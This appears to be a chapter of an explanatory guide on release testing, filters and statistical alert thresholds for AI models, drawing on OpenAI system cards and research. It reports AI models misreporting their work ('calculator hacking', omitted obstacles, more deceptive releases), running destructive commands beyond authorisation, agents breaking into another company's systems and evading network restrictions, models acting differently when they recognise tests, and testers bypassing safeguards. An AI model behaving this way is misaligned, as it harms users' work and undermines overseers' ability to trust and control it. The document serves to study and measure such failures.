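Checking both prompts and responses helped less than one might hope, evidently because the two checks miss mostly the same cases. In cybersecurity, the system caught 74.9% of cases from prompts, 79.8% from responses and 80.6% overall. If the overall figure counts anything that either check caught, it would have been about 95% had the two checks made independent mistakes.

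Determined attackers were more successful than the test cases at getting past the safeguards. In every round of its testing, often within hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found methods that bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards across many tasks. OpenAI worked to block the specific methods the institute reported, but the institute expects to find more. Its testers had far more information about the filter than ordinary attackers would, so these results don't give a miss rate for live traffic either.

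OpenAI also made the model itself less cautious. In its tests of harmless biology requests without the filter, over-refusal fell from 8.3% for GPT-5.5 to 1.1% for Sol. Unsafe responses to the most severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. Pairing a more permissive model with a good filter can be sensible, since the filter affects only the requests it flags, while an overcautious model can worsen its answer to any request. But the filter's misses become more serious, because the model is less likely to refuse the requests that get through.

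### Different thresholds for different users

Both companies exempt some vetted users from part of the filter. The cost rule supports this, because the probability of harm depends on who is asking as well as what they ask. If a virology question from an unknown user has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, a filter with a threshold of 0.02% should block it. If vetted researchers are a hundredth as likely to mean harm, the probability for them is about 0.005%, and the filter should allow the same question.

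Vetting can also miss malicious users and block honest ones. A malicious user who gets approval can do more damage than an anonymous one, so OpenAI keeps monitoring vetted users and still blocks the most dangerous help. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, but its biology programme and Anthropic's life sciences programme accept only organisations. A biologist working alone may therefore have a good reason to ask and still get the weaker model.

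## Testing a candidate against its targets

After training a candidate and setting its filters, a developer has to find out whether the candidate meets its targets before releasing it to everyone. The table lists the usual tests, with the cheapest and least risky at the top.

| Test | What the developer does | What it can find | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Runs the candidate on a fixed set of prompts and grades the responses | Changes in correctness or over-refusal on familiar kinds of request | Blocks if the metric has a target, otherwise informs |
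| Safety evaluation | Uses prompts and attacks designed to provoke harmful responses | Serious harms that ordinary prompts rarely bring out | Blocks |
| Expert use | Has specialists try the candidate freely | Faults nobody has written a test for | Informs |
| Small A/B test | Gives a random share of users the candidate and compares them with users of the current version | How the candidate behaves in real use | Mostly informs |

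A test works as a release gate only if the developer decides beforehand which result would stop the launch. OpenAI's safety evaluations have been able to stop a launch since at least May 2025. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that OpenAI also uses its "Challenging Prompts", the difficult prompts described earlier, in launch decisions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses hadn't returned.

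OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests without the filters, so the model has to meet the safety standard by itself. A developer that does this also needs to test the whole assistant with the filters on. Otherwise it would miss problems like the one with candidate B, whose over-refusal rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4% when the filter's false blocks were included.

Expert trials are hard to turn into a pass-or-fail release test because they rarely produce a number. Despite its testers' doubts, OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. Experts also see few responses. If an assistant gets 2% of dosing questions wrong, a pharmacist who tries 50 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. But if the pharmacist finds a fault that others can reproduce, the developer should hold the release until it has measured how common the fault is.

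An A/B test comes last because it exposes real people to the candidate. It also reveals little about rare harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes A/B measurements for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but warns that they have wide error bars because bad responses are rare and the tests are small.

### "No significant regression"

Developers often report that a candidate shows no statistically significant regression. A difference is significant at the 5% level if two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a result isn't significant, chance could explain the gap, but the candidate could still be worse.

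OpenAI described minor regressions in GPT-5.6's tests with images as "not statistically significant". On prompts with extremist content, the share of responses that violated policy rose from 1.4% for GPT-5.5 to 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer would need about 2,500 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large. OpenAI doesn't say how many it used, so readers can't tell whether the failure rate stayed the same or nearly doubled.

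A gate that requires "no significant regression" also rewards small tests, because a regression is less likely to reach statistical significance when the developer collects less data.

A better gate uses a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening the developer agrees beforehand to accept. The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change, roughly the range of true changes that fit the data. The candidate passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. In the table, the current version has an unsafe rate of 0.05% and the margin is 0.02 percentage points.

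| Conversations per version | Unsafe, current | Unsafe, candidate | 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant rise? | Passes the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 14 | −0.028 to +0.068 | No | No |
| 200,000 | 100 | 100 | −0.014 to +0.014 | No | Yes |
| 200,000 | 100 | 115 | −0.007 to +0.022 | No | No |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,120 | +0.001 to +0.011 | Yes | Yes |

With 20,000 conversations per version, the data are consistent with anything from a halving of the unsafe rate to more than a doubling. A rule based only on statistical significance would still pass this candidate, but it would reject the one in the bottom row, even though that candidate's rise is almost certainly too small to matter by the developer's own standard.

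The margin is a value judgement, like the weights and limits in earlier sections. The invented assistant has 10 million conversations a day, so a margin of 0.02 percentage points allows up to 2,000 more unsafe responses a day. Whoever approves the margin should see that figure, and should approve it before anyone sees the results, because afterwards someone could choose a margin just large enough for the candidate to pass.

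### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the developer wants to tell an unsafe rate of 0.05% from one of 0.07%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The number of conversations needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

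The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0005 and p₂ = 0.0007, the first factor is 7.84, the square bracket is about 0.0012 and the denominator is 0.00000004, so n is about 235,000. At that sample size, the developer would expect about 118 unsafe responses from the current version and 165 from the candidate. With 20,000 conversations per version, the expected counts would be 10 and 14, and the power would be about 13%.

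A non-inferiority test needs a similar amount of data. If both versions have a true safety failure rate of 0.05%, the developer needs about 196,000 conversations per version for an 80% chance of showing that the candidate's rate is less than 0.02 percentage points higher. Halving that margin to 0.01 points quadruples the number to about 785,000 per version.

Grader errors further increase the number of conversations needed. If the grader wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, the measured rates become about 0.15% and 0.17%. The gap is still 0.02 points, but random variation is larger, so telling the rates apart takes about 627,000 conversations per version instead of 235,000.

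Absolute targets need large samples too. Candidate B has an unsafe rate of 0.09% against a limit of 0.10%. The developer would need about 600,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of showing that B's true rate is below the limit, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a candidate at the limit. It could instead pass any candidate with at most 100 unsafe responses in 100,000 conversations, but then a candidate with a true rate of 0.11% would pass nearly one time in five.

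The invented assistant has enough traffic for some of these tests. An A/B test that gave the candidate 1% of traffic would collect 235,000 conversations in under three days, although grading them and an equal number from the current version would take a lot of work. But if only one conversation in 1,000 is about a child's medicine, the test would collect 100 of those a day, and detecting the same rise within that group would take more than six years.

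Developers therefore often use difficult prompts, on which failures are common. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 7% rate takes only about 2,200 prompts per model, which saves a lot of grading. But this helps only if a change on difficult prompts predicts a change in ordinary use.

### False alarms from many metrics

A developer who tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level will get at least one false alarm 64% of the time when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a looser 10% level and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. At that level, 20 unchanged metrics would produce two false alarms on average. OpenAI reported four significant changes in its forecasts for ChatGPT. Disallowed sexual content rose, while bad responses about mental health, concealed uncertainty and false claims of finished work fell. If OpenAI tested about 20 categories,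 as it had in earlier research, one or two of the four changes could easily be due to chance.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of metrics. Testing each of 20 metrics at 0.25% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%. But distinguishing a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.07% would then take about 448,000 conversations per version, and with a fixed amount of data the developer would miss more real regressions. OpenAI's loose significance level makes sense for deciding what to investigate, since a false alarm wastes some staff time while a missed regression affects users.

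When a candidate must pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail, adding guardrails doesn't make a bad release more likely. A candidate whose true worsening on any one guardrail exceeds the margin has at most about a 2.5% chance of release. But each added guardrail makes it harder for good candidates to pass. A candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent guardrails has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising the overall chance to 82% requires a 99% chance on each, which takes about 459,000 conversations per version for the same 0.02-point margin. A developer should therefore keep its list of guardrails short.

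Testing many candidates also makes a false pass more likely. If ten candidates are all slightly too unsafe and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. Retesting the winner on new conversations greatly reduces that risk.

### Simulating a launch with past conversations

OpenAI has developed a test that falls between a set of difficult prompts and an A/B test. It uses real conversations, but no user sees the candidate's responses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

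1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to and including each message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then grade the responses. The share that fails is the forecast for live use.
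5. After the launch, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests sent through the API, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and claims to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

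The researchers forecast rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking and ran the same analysis retrospectively for earlier models. The table compares how often the simulation and OpenAI's difficult prompts correctly predicted whether disallowed content would become more or less common. It covers nine categories over three launches.

| Actual change in the live rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
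|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation did much better than the difficult prompts on large changes, which matter most for a launch decision. But three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model gave an unsafe response to the extremism prompts and they therefore predicted no change. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than a coin toss.

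The forecasts of exact rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. A few errors were far larger. One was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

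A developer could also assume that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer doesn't know before launch which categories those will be.

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before its launch, then improved the method and registered new forecasts before looking at the live results. After looking, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and both corrections made their method look worse. The method's final advantage over using difficult prompts to forecast rates was only just significant (p = 0.047), and with the pre-launch forecasts it wasn't significant (p = 0.13). To their credit, the researchers disclose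 all of this, but the evidence is less conclusive than "pre-registered" suggests.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and ChatGPT itself. Without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since improved the simulation and, for GPT-5.6's card, tested it by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2. This test checks how realistic the setting is, but not whether forecasts for a new model come true. OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, so developers who want to learn from their forecasts should keep the old version of the simulation running until they have checked them.

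### What the simulation can and can't find

Models can often recognise a test, and may behave better when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each traditional test they tried. The simulation can also reveal faults nobody had thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before launch. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period.

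OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would occur 50 times a day in the invented assistant, even if every conversation contained just one response. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers still need safety evaluations that look for very rare harms directly.

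Assistants that use tools are harder to simulate. A candidate that can delete files or send messages might do real damage in a test on live systems, so another model simulates the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, asking a model to pick the real session from a real and simulated pair. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. That raised the rate to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 42%.

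Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public ones could be used instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new final responses to these conversations, and their failure rates were on average within a factor of about three of the rates in live use. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a rare one, but not to detect a 40% increase. The forecasts were far worse for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to tool use and long tasks, which the older, shorter WildChat conversations seldom involve.

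Public conversations can also be used to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had a GPT-5.4 judge look for any misaligned behaviour in responses from 15 models made by four companies. Anthropic researchers had also tested 11 of these models with invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models, but the close match with a competitor's test makes a large bias less likely.

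### Regressions that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 despite what it called "light regressions". On OpenAI's difficult prompts, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every category, but worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the assistant).

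The A/B tests suggested, with low confidence, that GPT-5.1 Instant had got worse on emotional reliance since October. They showed with high confidence that GPT-5.1 Thinking had improved on emotional reliance, although results on the difficult prompts had shown a slight regression. OpenAI launched both models and said it would keep investigating.

Live data later showed that some of these regressions weren't light. According to Williams and colleagues, hateful responses rose from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 Thinking to 38.0 with GPT-5.1 Thinking, and harassment rose from 32.0 to 70.4. Sexual content fell from 69.4 to 53.0, although the difficult prompts had also shown a regression there. Changes in how people used ChatGPT may explain part of this, but the rise in the failure rate for hate on the difficult prompts, from 11.7% to 15.9%, was too small to suggest that the live rate would more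 than triple.

The simulation also produced the forecast, described earlier, that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Sol anyway in July 2026 because the absolute rate, 0.07%, was still low.

There is a good case for the decision to release Sol. Large relative changes are common when rates are tiny, and a rule against all of them would block nearly every release. In the forecast, bad responses about mental health also fell from 0.03% to 0.02%, and disallowed content overall stayed about the same. Many people would accept slightly more sexual content in exchange for fewer responses that reinforce someone's delusions. These rates describe the model without its filters, so users might see less of this content. Holding Sol back would also have delayed benefits such as better answers to clinicians' questions.

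But OpenAI did not say what rate would be too high. Nearly every category of disallowed content is rare in absolute terms, so without a stated limit the same reasoning could justify a doubling as easily as a 40% rise. On the invented assistant's traffic, the 40% rise would add at least 2,000 bad responses a day.

The forecast is also uncertain, and the true change could be a fall or a rise well above 40%. A 40% rise is smaller than the method's typical error, and for changes of about that size the method had predicted the direction correctly only 57% of the time. For sexual content, the simulation had got the direction wrong at all three earlier launches. OpenAI has improved it since, but on the difficult prompts Sol did very slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content.

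Accepting the increase was probably reasonable, since the likely harm was small and OpenAI could check the live rate after launch. But the decision would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had published a margin beforehand, such as 0.03 points for sexual content and a much smaller one for sexual content involving minors.

The "low absolute rate" argument is weaker for two other regressions in Sol. On difficult prompts about gore, the share of responses within policy fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708. OpenAI pointed to its extra protections for users it believes may be under 18, but these don't explain why the decline was acceptable for adults. Sol also took serious unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated coding work by OpenAI's staff. In one real case, a user had allowed it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When it couldn't find them, it ran destructive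 clean-up commands on three others, which may have destroyed someone's unsaved work. OpenAI again said that absolute rates were low, but that is less reassuring when a single mistake can destroy weeks of work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, in late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found similar faults. It had planned to launch the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a "trade-off", and that the model hadn't quite met the bar.

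The trade-off here was between finishing tasks and staying within limits. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become less "lazy", meaning it left tasks unfinished less often. But it also carried on without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Training a model to get past obstacles can easily teach it to bypass restrictions that users set deliberately.

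OpenAI may have been stricter this time partly because its previous model had set a higher standard. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Any failure by the next model would therefore be a regression. Blocking the release also had limited downsides, because users could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

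But outsiders can't check the decision against a rule. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't name. None of these articles gives the scores or the threshold for launch. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny at the time and had just paused other work on its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions. GPT-6.1's regressions may have been much larger than Sol's, or OpenAI may have become less willing to accept regressions of the same size.

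OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models only recently, after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 Astra still had some regressions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so OpenAI evidently didn't require the new model to match GPT-6 Astra on everything. OpenAI also found that the new model was easier to jailbreak, and responded by adjusting when the model refuses high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising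 tests than GPT-6 Astra, so their similar scores are weaker evidence that the two models behave alike in real use.

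## Turning a target into an alert threshold

An assistant that passes a release test can later miss its targets, because users change what they ask and developers change prompts, filters and servers. Developers therefore keep measuring the assistant in live use and set thresholds for raising an alert.

Using the target itself as the alert threshold works badly. Suppose the target is at most 0.10% unsafe responses and the developer grades 5,000 conversations an hour. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 0.10% would exceed the threshold by chance in 38% of hours, and people would soon ignore the alerts. A good threshold depends on the target, the noise in the measurement, and the consequences of false and late alarms, so two developers with the same target can be right to choose different thresholds.

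### Error budgets and burn rate

Companies that run websites have dealt with this problem for years. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, part of its guidance on keeping online services reliable, starts from an error budget, the number of bad responses that a target permits over a period. (An SLO, or service level objective, is Google's term for a target.) The invented assistant has 10 million conversations a day, so a limit of 0.10% gives it a budget of 300,000 unsafe responses over 30 days. The burn rate measures how fast the assistant is using that budget:

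burn rate = observed bad rate / permitted bad rate

A burn rate of 1 uses up the budget in exactly 30 days, and a burn rate of 10 uses it up in three.

Google recommends calling someone immediately if a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in an hour. Thirty days is 720 hours, so this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. The table shows Google's suggested starting values and what they would mean for two possible targets.

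| Budget spent | Window | Burn rate | Alert at a 0.10% target | Alert at a 0.05% target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 0.72% | Call someone now |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.60% | 0.30% | Call someone now |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.10% | 0.05% | Open a ticket for the next working day |

Google rejects several simpler rules. An alert that fired whenever the error rate over ten minutes reached the target could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly target. Requiring the fault to last an hour would delay the alert as long for a total failure as for a minor one. Google prefers to check a long window and a short one together, such as the last hour and the last five minutes, so that the alert stops soon after the fault does.

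Halving the target halves every threshold in the table because the burn rate doesn't account for sampling noise. Ignoring that noise is reasonable for a busy web server, which can record whether each request succeeded, but it works less well for an assistant, whose developer usually has to grade a sample.

Google's starting values are also too lax for many of an assistant's faults. The one-hour alert would fire only after about 6,000 unsafe responses in an hour. If the unsafe rate doubled from 0.10% to 0.20%, the burn rate would be 2, which would open a ticket but not trigger a call to anyone.

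For correctness, the one-hour alert could never fire. The assistant's target of 90% allows 10% of conversations to end without a right answer, so a burn rate of 14.4 would mean that 144% of conversations ended that way. The six-hour alert would fire only once correctness had fallen to 40%. Google warns of the same problem for services with a 90% availability target. A developer can still use a budget for goals like these, but has to choose much lower burn rates.

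### Harms that shouldn't have a budget

An error budget makes sense for gory passages in stories, but not for real help with a biological weapon, where the developer should want to know about even one case. Google says that when each failure matters a lot, it may be worth investigating every one, although the alert then comes too late to prevent that failure. The alert can still help the developer stop the next attempt, since someone who has got past a filter once will probably try again.

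A sample isn't enough for such an alert. Grading 5,000 conversations an hour covers 1.2% of the invented assistant's traffic, so a harmful response that happened once a day would take 83 days on average to appear in the sample. The developer has to screen every conversation with a fast classifier. Like the filter described earlier, that classifier could produce about 50,000 false flags a day. A slower model and then a person need to check the flags, and the alert should fire on one confirmed case.

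Some harms are serious but too frequent for every case to be treated as an emergency. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 unsafe responses about suicide or self-harm per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4 Thinking. At that rate, an assistant giving 10 million responses a day would produce 370 of them, any of which could contribute to a death. The developer could have people review each case it finds and reserve the urgent alert for a rise in the number.

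### Setting an alert on a sample

For commoner faults, the developer can count the bad responses in each hour's sample. With 5,000 graded conversations and a true unsafe rate of 0.10%, it should expect five. The actual count will vary by chance, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count k when the expected count is m:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

With m = 5, the chance of 13 or more is 0.20% and the chance of 14 or more is 0.07%. A developer who wants fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours should therefore alert at 14. That count corresponds to a measured rate of 0.28%, nearly three times the target.

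If the developer halves the target to 0.05%, the expected count falls to 2.5, but the alert threshold falls only to 10. Halving the threshold too, to 7, would make the alert go off by chance in 1.4% of hours, or about once every three days. Random variation shrinks more slowly than the expected count, so a stricter target needs a threshold that is a larger multiple of the expected count, in this case 4 instead of 2.8.

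The next table shows how long each alert would take, on average, to notice a lasting rise in the unsafe rate.

| True unsafe rate after the rise | Target 0.10%, alert at 14 | Target 0.05%, alert at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | No breach | 31 hours |
| 0.15% | 46 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 0.20% | 7.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 0.30% | 1.6 hours | 1.1 hours |

Under the stricter target, the alert detects any given rate of unsafe responses sooner, but it takes 31 hours instead of 7.4 to detect a doubling of the rate. Before the doubling is detected, the hypothetical assistant would give about 6,500 more unsafe responses than the stricter target allows, compared with about 3,100 more than the looser target allows. A developer who tightens a target without grading more conversations may be slower to notice when an update doubles the rate.

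Increasing the sample to 20,000 graded conversations an hour cuts the average delay in noticing a doubling of the rate from 31 hours to 2.8. With a 0.05% target, the expected hourly count is then 10 and the alert threshold is 22.

### False alarms and late alarms

The developer can choose a false alarm rate other than one per 1,000 hours. The table shows the effects of moving the alert threshold when the target is 0.10%. The last two columns assume that a fault doubles the unsafe rate.

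| Alert at | False alarms per 30 days | Average delay | Extra unsafe responses before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 1.8 hours | 770 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.3 hours | 1,400 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 7.4 hours | 3,100 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 20.5 hours | 8,600 |

Lowering the alert from 14 to 12 adds three to four false alarms a month and avoids about 1,700 unsafe responses each time the rate doubles. If a false alarm takes someone half an hour of reading conversations, 12 is clearly better. If the alert triggers an automatic rollback, a false alarm could remove a good update for millions of people, and 16 may be better. The developer can also use both thresholds, notifying a person at 12 and rolling back automatically at 16.

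*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) studies a similar choice at the scale of a single response, which a monitor checks as the model writes it. False alarms interrupt users, and missed alarms give a false sense of security. The method uses data to set a threshold that controls whichever of these two error rates the developer chooses. This simple rule was competitive with more elaborate statistical monitors on mathematical reasoning and on prompts designed to provoke harm. A developer probably gains more from choosing the error rate carefully than from using a complicated alert.

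The calculations above assume that the true rate stays constant between faults, which it rarely does. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied considerably from week to week while a single model was deployed. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of the weekly variation.

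This extra variation produces more false alarms. If the invented assistant's hourly unsafe rate had a standard deviation of 30% around its average of 0.10%, an alert at 14 would go off by chance about four times a month instead of once every two months. The developer would need to raise the threshold to 17 to bring false alarms back below one in 1,000 hours. The Poisson distribution is only a starting point, and a developer should check any threshold against several weeks of its own past data.

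### When the grader makes mistakes

The counts so far also assume a perfect grader. Real graders have a sensitivity, the share of unsafe responses they flag, and a specificity, the share of safe responses they correctly pass. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and 0.10% of responses are unsafe. The share it flags is:

0.90 × 0.10% + 0.005 × 99.90% ≈ 0.59%

An hour's sample of 5,000 conversations produces about 29.5 flags, 25 of them on safe conversations. An alert set at 14 flags would go off almost every hour. To keep false alarms below one in 1,000 hours, the developer has to set the alert at 49 flags. Halving the target to 0.05% would only lower that threshold to 46.

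The false flags also make real changes harder to detect. If the unsafe rate doubled to 0.20%, the expected number of flags would rise only from 29.5 to 34. The alert would then take an average of 113 hours to fire, compared with 7.4 hours with a perfect grader.

The developer can fix most of this by having people check the flagged conversations, about 700 a day. If they make no mistakes, the expected count of confirmed unsafe responses at the target is 4.5 and the alert threshold is 13. The average delay in noticing a doubling falls back to about eight hours. That is a lot of conversations to read, but far fewer than the 120,000 the grader model covers each day.

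A developer can also correct the rate by calculation. Rogan and Gladen, two epidemiologists, published the usual formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the flagged rate as true flags plus false flags, as in the calculation above, and solving for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval. Both papers estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses with known correct labels. In the example, the flagged rate is 0.5895% before rounding, and the formula recovers the true rate, (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.10%.

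The formula works poorly when the true rate is low, because small errors in the specificity then have a large effect. If the developer used a specificity of 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, and with 99.4% it would be −0.01%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper about medical testing, notes that the formula gives a negative and therefore meaningless rate whenever the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate. Even with the right specificity, the corrected rate would be negative by chance in almost a fifth of the invented assistant's hourly samples.

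Measuring the specificity precisely enough takes a lot of labelling. With 10,000 safe conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points, which is larger than the target. Reducing the margin to 0.02 points takes nearly 480,000 conversations.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J, the formula's denominator, before trusting a corrected rate. The variance of the corrected rate grows in proportion to 1/J², so a poor grader makes the rate very unstable. This check is necessary but not enough for rare harms. The grader in the example has an excellent J of 0.895, yet its corrected rate is still too noisy for an hourly alert.

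Fiedler also warns against using one calibration for several models. In one test with biology questions, a shared calibration produced a confident estimate that one model was less accurate than another when it was more accurate. A developer faces the same risk after every update. If a new model's style lowered the grader's specificity from 99.5% to 99.2%, the old correction would give an unsafe rate of about 0.43%, even though the true rate was still 0.10%. The developer should therefore label a fresh set of responses after each major update.

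### A grader that never raises an alarm

No formula can correct a grader that flags nothing. When the flagged rate is zero, the correction formula gives a failure rate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while a person who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

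The grader model had flagged many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but none was counted as a failure. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the grader's scores. The scoring categories also didn't cover mistakes with the shopping basket or with confirming an order, so the grader filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice".

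These were generated conversations with one assistant, and they over-represented the complicated orders that the gate handles worst, so the exact figures won't apply elsewhere. But the wiring fault could happen anywhere, and it's easy to test for. Google suggests sending artificial requests through services with little traffic. A developer could similarly plant known bad responses in the grader's queue and check that the alert fires.

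Suspiciously good results should also trigger an alert. If the true unsafe rate is 0.10%, a working grader that checks 5,000 conversations an hour has less than a one in three million chance of finding no unsafe ones for three hours in a row. If this happens, the grader has probably broken.

### Pairing alerts

Safety and over-refusal need paired alerts, as they need paired measurements before release. Suppose someone tightens a filter on the invented assistant, and unsafe responses fall from 0.09% to 0.05% while over-refusal rises from 0.9% to 1.4%. At the 1% limit, the developer would expect 50 over-refusals an hour in its sample and alert at 74. The new rate would produce 70 an hour on average, and the alert would usually fire within a few hours.

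Correctness also needs its own alert. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the share of responses within policy from 27.3% to 92.6% on difficult mental health prompts and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. This trade would be easy to accept, but a developer should notice that it is making it. The addendum gives no over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether the updated model also refused more harmless requests.

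### Alerts for groups of users

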